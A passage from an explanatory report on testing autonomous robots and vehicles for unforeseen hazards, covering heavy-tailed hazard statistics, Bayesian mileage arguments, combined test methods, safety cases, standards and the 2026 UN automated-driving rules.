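The person or tool that sorts the encounters must also be able to recognise a new kind. The labelling tool that Yildiz and colleagues built, for example, chose from a fixed list of conflicts, so it could not report one missing from the list. Wrong labels can also create false single sightings, which make the estimate too high.

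In *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties*, Gansch and Adee (2023) distinguish not knowing a quantity accurately from not knowing that something relevant exists, which they call *ontological uncertainty*. In their example, astronomers have a good model of two planets until an unknown third planet disturbs their orbits. More measurements of the two planets would have made the model more precise but still wrong. Gansch and Adee argue that developers can never entirely rule out such unknowns for robots in open surroundings. A Good–Turing estimate may indicate how often something new will turn up, but not what it will be or whether the robot can handle it.

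### Why fixing each hazard may barely help

Suppose the courier's team drives 100 million test miles and fixes the software after each new hazard. How much safer this makes the courier depends on how the risk is spread across hazards. The table compares two cases.

| | 10 common hazards | 100,000 rare hazards |
|---|---|---|
| How often each occurs | Once per million miles | Once per 10 billion miles |
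| Total rate before the repairs | 1 per 100,000 miles | 1 per 100,000 miles |
| Different hazards met during testing | 10 | About 995 |
| Total rate after the repairs | 0 | 1 per 101,000 miles |

The courier starts out equally dangerous whether it faces ten common hazards or 100,000 rare ones. The team meets all ten common hazards early and removes all the danger, but with the rare ones it makes nearly a thousand repairs and removes about 1% of the danger.

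Koopman (2018), a specialist in self-driving safety, presented this argument to a NASA workshop with slightly different numbers. In his example, a billion test miles reveal only 1% of the rare surprises, and fixing those raises the average distance between surprises from 1 million to 1.01 million miles. A distribution has a *heavy tail* when very many rare events make up a large share of the total. Koopman suggested, with a question mark, that real roads have such a distribution.

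A team can look for signs of a heavy tail in its own test records. In the case with rare hazards, the team would have about 1,000 dangerous encounters during testing, about 990 involving hazards it met only once. By the Good–Turing estimate, the next dangerous encounter would have about a 99% chance of involving a new hazard. In the case with ten common hazards, almost every later encounter would involve a hazard the team had already met.

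Ordinary software can also have a heavy tail of rare faults. In a study of large IBM systems, cited by Zhao and colleagues (2025), more than 60% of the faults were "5,000-year bugs", each of which caused a failure about once in 5,000 years of operation. Repairing many of these may improve safety less than repairing a few faults that cause failures every five years. Zhao and colleagues therefore question whether tests of specially chosen scenarios are always better than ordinary driving, since driving tends to reveal the faults that occur most often.

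The heavy-tail argument assumes that each repair removes only one hazard, but a broader repair could remove many. Teaching the courier to measure grip and slow down when its wheels slip might deal with snow, wet leaves, sand and spilled oil at once. If every repair removed 1,000 of the 100,000 hazards, the team would need only 100 repairs. For this reason, *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) recommends using road data to imagine whole classes of unusual situations.

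Asking for human help is another response that works for many hazards, because a robot can stop and ask even when it has not met the hazard before. Koopman, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, calls remote assistance an "unlikely hero" but says the industry must take its effectiveness more seriously. The Austin school bus incident, in which a remote agent gave the car a wrong answer, illustrates his concern.

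### Joining test miles with earlier evidence

Kalra and Paddock counted only driving as evidence when they arrived at their figure of 275 million miles. Engineers usually have other evidence before a robot reaches the street. For example, they may have thoroughly checked a simple backup system that stops the robot.

Bayesian inference can combine such knowledge with test results. Engineers start with a *prior*, a distribution representing how probable they consider each possible failure rate, and update it as results arrive. But few engineers can justify a complete distribution, and if a test produces no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on the prior they chose.

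*Conservative Bayesian inference* requires less information from engineers than a full prior would. In the 2020 paper by Zhao and colleagues, the engineers state a target, their confidence that the robot meets it and the lowest failure rate that current technology could achieve. The researchers then calculate which prior consistent with those statements gives the least favourable answer.

Suppose the engineers are 90% confident that a car is at least 100 times as safe as a human driver. They want to be 95% confident that it is at least as safe as a human driver. The least favourable prior puts 90% of the probability at exactly one hundredth of the human death rate and the other 10% just above the human death rate, where an unsafe car is hardest to detect.

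Among 100 car designs that match this prior, 90 meet the target and ten are slightly worse than human drivers. If each design were driven for 69 million miles, about 89.3 of the 90 and about 4.7 of the ten would have no deaths. Of these 94 designs, 89.3 meet the target, which is 95%. The engineers therefore need 69 million miles instead of 275 million.

The reduction in test miles depends on the engineers' initial confidence. Engineers who started with 10% confidence would need 476 million miles. Deaths during the test also sharply increase the miles required. After 43 deaths, supporting a claim of no more than 8.72 deaths per billion miles would take about 79 billion miles with 90% initial confidence, compared with about 5 billion under RAND's method.

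The 90% figure is the weakest part of the calculation when circumstances are unforeseen. Engineers may have good evidence that a backup system will stop the courier whenever it detects danger, but that evidence is of little use if the courier misclassifies a snowy verge as pale concrete and detects no danger. The calculation also cannot support a claim stricter than the original target, however many miles the car drives.

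Salako and Muhammad (2026) argue in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* that incomplete records can make even a cautious calculation too optimistic. They consider a safety monitor that either allows a car's planned move or intervenes, and that can fail by blocking a safe move or allowing a dangerous one. If the log records only that the monitor failed, not in which way, assessors may reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even when they try to allow for the missing detail.

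More detailed logs are difficult to produce. Once the monitor has made the car brake, nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise, so engineers have to reconstruct it with a model. Salako and Muhammad's calculations do not account for errors in these reconstructions.

### When the software or the surroundings change

The rule of three assumes that the same robot keeps meeting the same mix of conditions. In a mailing-list message quoted by Jones (2025) in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Strigini defended Kalra and Paddock's conclusion as correct if the system and its use stay the same and accident-free driving is the only evidence.

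Robotaxi software changes often, and *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) holds that test miles support a reliability claim only for the software version used to drive them. Suppose Waymo's 4,488 cars each drove 150 miles a day and received new software every month. The fleet would drive about 20 million miles on each version. If nobody died that month, the upper bound on the death rate would be about 15 per 100 million miles, nearly 14 times the human rate in 2013. Waymo could not simply add the miles driven on earlier versions, because an update can introduce a new fault, as its August 2025 release did with school buses.

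Discarding all earlier miles would waste evidence, since many updates change little. The 2020 paper by Zhao and colleagues extends conservative Bayesian inference to this problem. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, and the engineers again start with 90% confidence that it meets the target. The table shows how many more miles the new version must drive without a death to support the same claim. The same calculation applies if the car moves to a new city with unchanged software.

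| Confidence that the new version or city is no more dangerous | Further miles needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | About 19 million |
| 80% | About 170 million |

A doubt of 1% adds 19 million miles to the distance required. At 80% confidence, the new version needs more miles than the old one did because the engineers' 90% confidence applied only to the old version. For the new one, they have only the weaker belief that it is probably no worse.

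Some researchers instead extrapolate the trend across updates. Zhao, Robu and Flynn (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, did this with 51 months of Waymo data on disengagements, which are occasions when a human driver took over from the software. They found that such models could help companies plan their tests. The 2020 paper argues against basing safety decisions on the models, since an update could still make the software less safe after four years of steady improvement.

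A robot's surroundings can change while its software stays the same. A delivery robot that has driven only in summer has provided little evidence about how it will perform in winter, and a new type of electric scooter may appear in a city halfway through the test.

Miles also provide less evidence when many robots share the same conditions. The 829 Waymo cars in the San Francisco blackout all experienced the same event. For events that affect a whole city, the team should count years instead of miles. If the courier fleet has operated for two years without a city-wide network failure, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.5 such failures a year, regardless of the fleet's size.

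### Why simulated miles are weak evidence

By 2020, Waymo had driven more than 20 million miles on public roads and more than 10 billion in simulation. If simulated miles counted like real ones, 10 billion without a death would put the upper bound on the cars' death rate at about 1/36 of the human rate. A company could then show by simulation alone that its cars had a lower death rate than human drivers.

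In *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, the computer scientist Joseph Sifakis argues that simulated mileage has no technical value unless the manufacturer explains how it corresponds to real mileage. He adds that even a huge number of random simulated miles would not be enough, because the range of possible scenarios is practically endless.

Sifakis also doubts that testing only the hardest cases is enough. He cites simulation experiments in which success in a difficult situation did not guarantee success in an easier version with fewer vehicles. He wants testers to choose scenarios using statistics about real traffic.

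The 2025 paper by Zhao and colleagues offers a way to use such statistics. If testers know what share of encounters on real roads each kind makes up, they can multiply that share by the courier's failure rate in tests of that kind, then add up the results. The paper also proposes measuring how closely risk estimates from simulation match those from real driving. The figures below are invented.

| Kind of encounter | Share of encounters | Failure rate | Failures per million encounters |
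|---|---|---|---|
| Dry road | 98% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1.0 |
| Rain | 1.5% | 1 in 10,000 | 1.5 |
| Snow | 0.1% | 1 in 100 | 10.0 |
| Not yet seen | 0.4% | Unknown | Unknown |

Snow causes most of the known risk despite its small share, so the team should test it heavily. The 0.4% in the last row is the Good–Turing estimate. If the courier fails in one of every 100 encounters of a new kind, that row adds 40 failures per million, more than three times as many as the other rows together. The team cannot measure this failure rate in a simulator, because nobody knows which encounters to simulate.

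## Combining test methods: when it helps and how it is done

Every test method can miss faults, so engineers usually combine several. A second method adds to the cost of testing, and it makes the robot much safer only if it finds faults that the first one misses.

### When a second method helps

Suppose the courier's team uses method A, such as code review, and method B, such as simulated driving. Let *a* be the probability that A misses a particular fault, and *b* the probability that B misses it. Both vary from fault to fault. If A's result on a given fault has no bearing on B's chance of finding it, both miss that fault with probability *ab*. Across all faults,

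average of *ab* = (average of *a*) × (average of *b*) + covariance of *a* and *b*.

The covariance is positive if faults that are hard to find with A also tend to be hard to find with B, and negative if they tend to be easy to find with B.

If two methods each miss 20% of faults on average and their misses are uncorrelated, together they miss 4%. Depending on how the misses are correlated, the joint figure can be anywhere from 0 to 20%. Suppose the courier's software has ten faults and each method always misses two of them. Together they find all ten if they miss different faults, but if they miss the same two, the second method finds nothing new.

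*Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) derives this result from earlier models of N-version programming, in which separately written programs tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. It also shows why repeating one method brings diminishing returns. Two independent rounds of A miss a fault with probability *a*². Averaged over faults, *a*² equals the square of the average *a* plus the variance of *a*, so a second round adds less when *a* varies more between faults.

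Mixing methods is often better than repeating one. Since (*a* − *b*)² cannot be negative,

average of *ab* ≤ ½ × (average of *a*² + average of *b*²).

If two rounds of method A would leave as many faults as two rounds of method B, one round of each will leave no more than two rounds of either. When several methods are equally good in this sense, Littlewood et al. recommend spreading the effort across them as evenly as possible.

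However, mixing two methods can be worse than repeating the stronger one when the other is much weaker. If A misses each fault with probability 10% and B misses each fault with probability 90%, two rounds of A leave 1% of the faults undetected, while one round of each leaves 9%.

These averages count every fault equally, although some faults cause failures far more often than others. The same formula holds if engineers weight each fault by its share of the failures.

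### What railway students missed

Littlewood and colleagues illustrated their model with an experiment on railway signalling software. Computer science students learned either to check code by reading it or to test a program by running it, then looked for eight seeded faults in each of two simulated programs. The faults came from those that researchers had seen at signalling contractors. The results cover 27 checkers and 36 testers.

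| Method | Missed in program 1 | Missed in program 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Checking once | 41.2% | 44.0% |
| Testing once | 47.2% | 49.3% |
| Checking twice | 23.5% | 25.3% |
| Testing twice | 28.2% | 32.9% |
| Checking once and testing once | 19.9% | 17.9% |
| The same mix, if there were no correlation | 19.4% | 21.7% |

One round of each method did better than two rounds of either. In program 2, checkers and testers tended to miss different faults. For example, 94% of testers but only 15% of checkers missed one fault, while 81% of checkers but only 28% of testers missed another.

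Only the top two rows are direct observations. Each student did either checking or testing, so the researchers calculated the other figures from the miss rates for each fault. Eight faults per program are also too few to establish how the two methods correlate. The correlation of about −0.5 in program 2 could easily be due to chance.

The miss rates also depended on the type of fault. Checkers missed 70% of the faults involving train routes, while testers missed 29%. Of the other faults, checkers missed 33% and testers missed 55%. A team with similar figures from its own projects could plan more testing for a program where it expects many route faults.

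Similarly, in the robot table-leg experiment by Araiza-Illan, Pipe and Eder, random tests and model checking each exposed violations that the other mostly missed.

### The York proposal

Alexander and colleagues propose that teams pursue several coverage criteria at once. They worry most about tests that a computer generates purely to satisfy one criterion. A coverage measure does less harm when people design the tests for other reasons and then use the measure to check what they forgot.

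They therefore suggest using other criteria to make each test demanding and situation coverage to check the whole set of tests. When a program generates the tests, situation coverage may be the main criterion or one of several.

The courier's team might start with tests from its requirements and hazard analysis, then search for collisions, and then sort every run into a grid of four surfaces, four kinds of weather and five kinds of road user. If 240 runs filled 66 of the 80 cells but left all five that combine grass with snow empty, an engineer could design an emergency-stop test on a snowy verge for each kind of road user. A program instructed only to fill the cells might produce less demanding tests, such as one in which the courier stands still on a snowy lawn while a pedestrian walks past.

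This use of coverage fits the evidence from ordinary software, where Gay et al. and Chen et al. found coverage useful for choosing which tests to add. The York experiments have mostly used situation coverage to generate tests, so they do not show how well it works as a final check.

### Feeding coverage back into the tests

*Coverage-driven verification* turns this kind of check into a loop. Chip designers had used it for more than a decade when *Model-Based, Coverage-Driven Verification and Validation of Code for Robots in Human-Robot Interactions* (Araiza-Illan, Western and colleagues, 2015) applied it to BERT2, a robot that hands objects to people. As in the table-leg task, the robot should release an object only if the person is looking at it, has a hand near it and is pulling on it.

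The test system has four parts. A generator puts together a sequence of actions for a simulated person, such as signalling to the robot and then looking away. A driver turns the sequence into movements and signals in the simulator, which runs the robot's real control code. Automatic checkers detect violations. For example, one measures the distance to the person's hand whenever the robot closes its own, and records a failure if the distance is less than 5 centimetres. A collector records coverage.

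The collector records which statements of the code have run, which checkers have had something to check, and which combinations of human and robot actions have occurred. Engineers then look for gaps and change the generator to fill them. The team covered all 20 possible combinations of actions in three batches.

| Batch | Combinations covered so far |
|---|---|
| 100 random tests | 7 of 20 |
| 160 tests from a model of the handover | 15 of 20 |
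| 180 tests from the model, with a shorter time limit | 20 of 20 |

In 55 of the 100 random tests, the simulated person never activated the robot. None of the 100 satisfied all three conditions for releasing the object, so the release code never ran. The team then used a model checker to find sequences that led to a release or to other missing combinations, and turned these sequences into tests. The last five combinations all required the robot to run out of time while reading its sensors, so the team shortened the time limit.

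In a separate set of tests aimed at the requirements, four tests generated from the model gave all eleven checkers something to check, which 200 random tests had failed to do. The robot's hand broke its speed limit in all 204 runs, so random tests alone would have found this fault.

The team reached 100% coverage of the combinations it had listed. But the list included only combinations in which the sensors were right, so coverage feedback would never have led to a test with a wrong sensor reading.

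### Letting three methods correct each other

In *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams*, Webster, Western and colleagues (2016) tested the same robot with both real and simulated people. They compared the results of three methods, and whenever these disagreed, they looked for the mistake and corrected the model, the simulator or the requirement.

The researchers used three methods to test whether at least 95% of robot-to-person handovers would succeed, as a factory might require, or at least 60%, which would be enough for a research robot. For formal verification, they described the robot and the person in about 300 lines of code, and a model checker calculated the probability of a successful handover across every possible run of this simplified model. They also ran simulations with the real control code and had ten volunteers each take an object from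 the real robot ten times.

| Step | Successful handovers | What the team learned |
|---|---|---|
| Formal model | Almost 100% | The robot should nearly always succeed |
| 100 simulated runs | 80% | The robot can drop the object, which the model had left out |
| 100 handovers to volunteers | 88% | The real robot rarely drops objects, but its sensors miss some hands and gentle pulls |
| 500 runs of the corrected simulator | 87.8% | The control software can crash |
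| Corrected formal model | 88.0% | The model had given the sensors too many chances to be right |

Before involving volunteers, the researchers had the real robot pick up and carry the object 100 times. It dropped the object three times, compared with 20 drops in 100 simulated runs. They then gave the simulator more realistic materials and motor limits, made its motion tracking fail occasionally, and let the simulated person pull more gently.

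The formal model needed a different correction. Entering the sensors' measured error rates hardly changed its result, because the modelled robot could keep reading its sensors until all three gave the right answer. The measured rates applied to whole handovers, not single readings, so the researchers allowed each sensor only one result per handover. The success rate then fell to 90.0%. Adding dropped objects lowered it to 88.2%, and adding the software crash lowered it to 88.0%.

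The close agreement at the end is weaker evidence than it looks. The final result of the formal model is almost exactly

0.929 × 0.969 × 0.980 × 0.998 = 0.880.

The model uses success rates for sensing pressure, sensing the hand's location, gripping the object and avoiding a crash. The first three came from the handovers to volunteers, so the model was bound to come close to the volunteers' result. The simulator also used measurements from those handovers, and Webster and colleagues acknowledge that the match makes the simulator look more accurate than it is. They could have checked its accuracy more independently by tuning it on data from five volunteers and predicting the results for the other five.

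The experiment's uncertainty also affects all three results. With 88 successes in 100 attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 80% to 93%. This range is still enough to conclude that the robot missed the factory target and met the research target.

The disagreements were more informative, revealing that the robot could drop the object and that the formal model represented the sensors incorrectly. Running many simulations also exposed the software crash, which occurred only once in 500 runs and never in the experiments. The load on the computer running the simulation may have caused the crash, but the researchers could not rule it out on the real robot.

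Webster and colleagues checked other requirements with all three methods but did not resolve the differences. The table shows how often the robot met four of these requirements.

| Requirement | Formal model | Simulation | Volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release the object if the person is ready | 88.0% | 446 of 446 | 88 of 98 |
| Keep hold of it if the person is not ready | 100% | 53 of 53 | Never tested |
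| Start at restricted speed | Not modelled | 437 of 500 | 78 of 98 |
| Move slowly within 10 cm of the person | Not modelled | Never tested | 90 of 90 |

The perfect simulation score in the top row came from a faulty test oracle. The oracle treated the person as ready only when the robot's sensors indicated it, so it missed every case in which a sensor was wrong. The human observers judged readiness for themselves and found ten failures. A team using only simulation would have had no reason to doubt the 446 passes.

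### Complete module tests and whole journeys

The BERT2 researchers could test the entire task at once because a handover is short. For larger systems, *Complete Agent-driven Model-based System Testing for Autonomous Systems* (Eder, Huang and Peleska, 2021) proposes testing the software modules exhaustively and then examining the whole vehicle with longer tests.

They call a set of tests *complete* if, given certain assumptions about the code, every correct program passes all of them and every faulty program fails at least one. Their example is a controller that decides when an autonomous freight train should accelerate, coast or brake. They start with a model of correct behaviour that has six internal states, and divide the possible inputs into 28 classes. In one class, for instance, the power is on and the train is moving towards an obstacle. A standard algorithm then generates about 600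 short tests that distinguish the correct controller from any faulty one.

Running one test per class normally relies on the uniformity hypothesis, the unchecked assumption that any member of a class can represent the rest. Eder et al. check this assumption by analysing the source code. It holds if the program has no extra states and uses the same conditions as the model.

These tests prove that the code matches the model, but they are poor tests of a train. In one of them, the train sets off, appears to be at its destination in the next step, and ends by accelerating again. The jump helps check how the controller handles strange inputs, but it does not resemble a real journey. Joining several module tests together does not produce a realistic journey either.

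For the whole train, the proposal therefore uses a tree in which each path is a physically possible journey with events such as an obstacle or an unreliable position reading. Experts must help build the tree, partly because a program cannot tell which journeys are meaningful. Software agents then run many journeys in parallel. A coordinating agent tracks which of the controller's state changes have occurred and directs other agents towards those that have not.

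Most of the journeys would take place in simulation. Eder and colleagues suggest repeating enough of them on a real train to cover every normal change of state in the module's model. This gives the team a clear point at which to stop its most expensive tests, and it links the system tests to what the module tests have already proved.

The proof applies to a real train only as far as the model matches that train. In the model, the example train always brakes at 1 metre per second squared, so it needs 242 metres to stop from 22 metres per second. If wet leaves on the rails halved its braking, it would need 484 metres. A controller that did not account for this would still pass all 600 tests, because it would match the model, which does not account for it either. Journeys on a real train would reveal the problem only if some of them took place on slippery rails.

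Eder and colleagues propose this approach in a position paper and leave its evaluation for future work. They also exclude neural networks, so the approach might suit the courier's braking controller but not its object recogniser.

### Which methods can expose which circumstances

The table compares the main methods across the four kinds of unforeseen circumstance. Its entries are based on how each method works, not on measured detection rates.

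| Method | Unlisted factor | Untried combination | Emergent interaction | Shared load or failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System coverage | No: missing code leaves no gap | Partly: MC/DC varies the conditions within one decision | No: it counts code, not exchanges | No: it looks at one robot's code |
| Requirements coverage | No: nobody wrote the requirement | Only if a requirement names it | Only if a requirement describes it | Only if a requirement covers the fleet |
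| Fixed scenarios | No: nobody scripted it | Only if a script includes it | No: other road users cannot react | Only if a script includes the fleet |
| Situation coverage | No: it is on no axis | Yes: an empty cell shows it | Partly: if road users can react | Only if the grid includes the fleet |
| Random or guided search | No: the program cannot vary it | Yes: the program mixes conditions | Yes: if road users can react | Only if the simulator includes the fleet |
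| Metamorphic testing | Sometimes: a general rule may break without it | Sometimes: if the combination breaks a rule | Sometimes: if road users can react | Only if the compared runs include the fleet |
| Fault injection | No: somebody must choose the fault | Yes: for faults added to other conditions | Partly: if others react to the fault | Yes: testers can cut a shared network |
| Model checking | No: the model leaves it out | Yes: within the model | Yes: within the model | Only if the model includes the fleet |
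| Real driving | Yes: if the robot happens to meet it | Yes: if it happens to occur | Yes: real people react | Yes: but many robots may fail at once |

Seven of the nine methods cannot expose a factor that nobody has listed. For a fault that depends on such a factor, each of the seven has a miss probability of 1, and so does any combination of them. If nobody has listed snow, a team could use all seven, report high coverage on each and still know nothing about how the courier behaves on snow.

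Most test methods can reveal a failure shared by multiple robots only if testers also simulate the whole fleet, including its network and remote operators.

### The courier in snow

Suppose the courier's team has used all seven of these methods and nobody has listed snow. The team then adds a metamorphic rule that the courier must brake earlier when the road offers less grip. If this rule has a 70% chance of exposing the fault, the chance of missing it falls from 100% to 30%. A week of winter driving that independently has a 50% chance of exposing the fault would halve that to 15%. These figures are invented, but one or two methods of a different kind can expose a fault that seven similar ones miss.

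After finding the fault, the team can use the result to improve the other methods, as Webster and colleagues did. Braking tests on a track show that the simulator gives snow the same grip as grass, so the team corrects the simulator. The collision search had found nothing on the snowy verge, but it now finds that the courier hits the crowd.

The team also adds a requirement for braking on snow, and the programmers write code to measure grip. Requirements coverage and system coverage fall until somebody tests these additions. Snow becomes a new value on the situation grid, and its empty cells point to further tests, such as snow on a steep hill. Each method can then find problems with snow that it would have missed before.

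This sequence still depends on something drawing the team's attention to grip or snow. If the metamorphic rule had covered only the colours of people's coats, and the winter had been mild, all nine methods could have missed the fault.

### What a mixed programme costs

Araiza-Illan and colleagues acknowledge that the main drawback of coverage-driven verification is the effort of building the automated test system. Handwritten tests produce results sooner, but the effort becomes worthwhile later, when the automated system fills gaps faster and engineers reuse parts of it for other tasks.

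Combining methods also gives a team more to maintain. After every change to the courier's software, the team may have to update a formal model, a simulator and a test track before it can compare their results. Webster and colleagues resolved the disagreements for only one measure, the success rate of a simple handover, and left the other requirements for later.

The money for a second method could also pay for more of the first. In the railway experiment, one round of checking and one of testing would leave 18.9% of the faults across both programs. If a round of testing costs twice as much as a round of checking, the same money would pay for three different people to check the code, which on the same data would leave only about 16%. Combining the methods was better when each round cost the same.

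### When methods fail together

Test methods that use the same simulator are all affected by its errors. Suppose the courier's simulator makes 10% of the faults undetectable by any method, and each method misses 20% overall. Two methods would then jointly miss about 11% of the faults, instead of the 4% expected if their misses were independent. Five methods would miss just over 10%, instead of 0.03%. Adding more simulated methods could never reduce the share of missed faults below 10%, but a few tests on a real track might.

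Test methods that use different tools can still share an assumption. Webster and colleagues deliberately studied users who knew the robot and wanted the handover to succeed. Their volunteers practised until they had succeeded three times in a row, the simulated person always cooperated, and the formal model did not allow the person to lose interest. The success rate of about 88% found by all three methods therefore applies to cooperative, trained people, and it provides little evidence about a distracted worker who has never seen the robot.

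A team can reduce this overlap by having different people choose the conditions for each method and by including at least one method that does not use the shared simulator. Different people may still make some of the same mistakes, as Knight and Leveson's experiment suggests.

### How little is known about the best mix

The evidence for particular combinations is limited. The railway experiment used students and 16 seeded faults, and Littlewood and colleagues called for systematic measurements in realistic industrial settings. None of the three robot and train projects compared its combination with an equally expensive programme based on one method. Their results show that different methods can expose different problems, but not how a team should divide its budget among them.

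A team can collect some of this evidence itself. It could seed 50 faults in the courier's software, give each method the same budget, and record which faults each one finds. If code review and simulation keep missing the same faults, the team could replace some of the review or simulation with track tests and measure again. It could also record which method found each real fault, although faults that every method missed would not appear in that record until they showed up during street operation.

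## Safety cases, operating limits and monitoring after deployment

Before a robot goes into service, someone has to judge whether the evidence for its safety is good enough. Engineers often set out their reasoning in a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The argument divides this main claim into smaller claims, gives evidence for each, and explains why the main claim follows from them.

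Suppose the courier's team claims that the courier is acceptably safe on paved city roads, at up to 50 km/h, when no snow is falling. The team argues that the courier will seldom hurt anyone if it detects people, brakes in time and stops when a part fails. The team also uses the courier's driving record as direct support for the main claim.

| Claim | Evidence | Doubt that remains |
|---|---|---|
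| The courier detects people in its path | Simulated and track tests by day and night | The tests may leave out people who look unusual, such as those carrying large umbrellas |
| It brakes in time | Track tests on tarmac and grass | Nobody tested it on snow |
| It stops when a part fails | Fault injection on the camera and brakes | The courier may not notice a failure of another kind |
| It rarely hits anyone | 30,000 miles without a collision | The true rate could still be one collision per 10,000 miles |

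If an assessor is 95% confident in each of the first three claims and the argument needs all of them, the combined doubt can be as high as 15%. The driving record can offset some of this doubt because it bears directly on the main claim.

The argument can also fail when every row in the table is true. It doesn't cover what happens if 300 couriers lose their network at once, so an assessor who checks only the evidence in the table will not find that gap.

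### What ISO 21448, UL 4600 and SACE ask for

ISO 21448, a road-vehicle standard published in 2022, deals with harm from vehicles that work as designed. It sorts scenarios into four groups by whether the developers know about them and whether the vehicle handles them safely. For the courier, the groups might include these examples.

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Stopping for a pedestrian on dry tarmac | Meeting a pedestrian with a large umbrella, after a test has exposed the problem |
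| Unknown | Passing an ice sculpture that nobody thought of | Leaving the road onto snow |

Testing is meant to shrink both unsafe groups. When the team knows that the courier fails to recognise people with umbrellas, it can retrain the recogniser or restrict where the courier drives, then test again. To find unsafe scenarios that nobody knows about, the team needs tests that can produce situations it did not anticipate, such as random simulations and long drives on real roads. Each scenario found this way becomes known, and the team can then deal with it.

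Nobody can count the unsafe scenarios that are still unknown, so the team has to estimate the remaining risk and argue that it is acceptable.

Tahir objected in his 2020 University of York blog post that the standards of the time, including a forerunner of ISO 21448, assumed a human driver would take over in an emergency. ISO 21448, published in 2022, applies to every level of driving automation, including cars that never need a driver.

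UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020 and in its third edition since 2023, covers the safety case itself. According to Tahir, the evidence should include formal analysis, tests with and without knowledge of the code, and driving on closed courses and public roads. The standard also contains long lists of topics that developers should address or justify leaving out, which may remind a team of something it forgot. But Tahir points out that the standard cannot prescribe everything, so developers still have to work out much of the case for their own vehicle.

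York researchers published SACE, their guidance on assuring autonomous systems in complex environments, in 2022. It covers robots in general and includes safety case templates. Activity 29 is to check whether the test cases sufficiently cover the scenarios in which the system may operate. Proma and colleagues designed their tests of the mine drone to carry out this check.

A safety case that cited full coverage of the 32-cell grid in their drone experiment would still have to justify their assumption that earlier tests had covered the drone's components sufficiently. It would also have to explain why 32 cells can represent the thousands of combinations in their model of the mine. Developers who follow SACE are separately expected to show what the robot will do if it leaves the conditions it was designed for.

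BSI's *Road vehicles safety for automated driving systems* gives more specific guidance for cars, lorries and buses that drive themselves under stated conditions. It covers design, testing and the period after deployment, but exempts any system that was already in operation or development when the document was published.

### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, the UN forum that harmonizes vehicle rules adopted two instruments on automated driving. Their technical requirements are very similar, but they take effect in different ways.

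Global Technical Regulation No. 26 entered the UN's Global Registry the same day. Twelve members voted for it, including China, the European Union, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and three abstained, according to *ADS* (2026), a page on the vehicle-regulation tracking site GlobalAutoRegs. The regulation sets no common date by which manufacturers must start to comply. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each country that has signed the underlying agreement is expected to start adopting some or all of the text into its national rules. A country that finds it cannot do so must explain why in writing.

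UN Regulation No. 185 belongs to an older agreement under which countries recognise each other's vehicle approvals. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of it on 30 July 2026. Unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, the regulation counts as adopted and enters into force at the end of January 2027. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave a wait of roughly one month, which doesn't match the treaty notice.

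Both instruments require the manufacturer to have a *safety management system*, a set of procedures for finding and controlling risks throughout the life of the driving system. Auditors examine these procedures. The manufacturer must also test the system in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, present a safety case, fit a data recorder, and monitor and report on its vehicles after release.

The standard is a competent and careful human driver. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) says the manufacturer has to show that it meets this standard with claims, arguments and evidence, because the rules do not prescribe fixed test procedures. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's account of the January draft, says it prescribes no single performance measure with a clear pass mark.

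### Coverage and simulators under the UN rules

The UN working group is also writing guidance on interpreting the rules. The guidance creates no new obligations, and the forum is due to adopt it in March 2027. The drafts show how assessors might judge coverage.

A European Commission proposal summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026) would allow four things to be considered, along with how they depend on each other: the operating environment, the vehicle's driving abilities, the types of scenario and compliance with traffic rules. According to a footnote, none of the four can robustly document coverage on its own. The Commission proposal resembles the York proposal to pursue several coverage criteria at once, but contains no target percentage and no method for combining the four.

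Definitions also affect what manufacturers must cover. The group Sentient Futures proposed counting animals as road users. Some experts asked whether a car would then have to respond to insects, and the experts agreed to discuss the definition further. The regulation already lists animal behaviours in as much detail as those of pedestrians and cyclists.

After reading the safety case, an assessor may run *confirmatory tests* to check its claims. The draft guidance allows these tests inside the operational design domain, at its boundary or outside it. An assessor could therefore test the courier on a snowy verge, even though its domain is paved roads.

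If the vehicle crashes during the manufacturer's road tests or these confirmatory tests, the draft guidance calls for an analysis of the cause. If the driving system contributed, the manufacturer must show before approval how it has dealt with the problem.

The rules also require simulators to meet credibility criteria. An assessor may run confirmatory tests in simulation, but only for conditions the simulator can simulate credibly. For example, if engineers have compared a simulator's braking distances with real ones on wet and dry tarmac, its results may be credible for those surfaces but not for snow. The check is weaker if the assessor and the manufacturer use the same simulator, since an undetected error would affect both sets of results.

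The drafts give less guidance on how many tests are enough. In the passage on testing the vehicle's response when it can no longer continue normally, an earlier version mentioned numbers of users and statistical methods for judging sample size. The revised text removes both and encourages the manufacturer to justify which scenarios it chose and how many. Another passage does encourage manufacturers to provide calculations for the number of people who take part in tests, and says that these people should not all be engineers.

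### Runtime monitors

A *runtime monitor* is a separate program that checks for signs of danger while the robot is operating and can slow the robot, stop it or call for help.

A monitor can sometimes detect an unforeseen circumstance without recognising it. On grass, full braking should slow the courier by about 3.4 metres per second every second, but on packed snow the figure is only about 2. A monitor that compares expected and actual deceleration would detect the difference within moments, even if its programmers had never considered snow.

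But this may be too late. If the courier leaves the road at 30 km/h, 16 metres from the crowd, it will still be moving at about 9 km/h when it reaches them, even if it immediately brakes as hard as the snow allows. The monitor could sound the horn, steer towards a gap and warn other couriers to stay off the verges, but it couldn't stop the courier in time.

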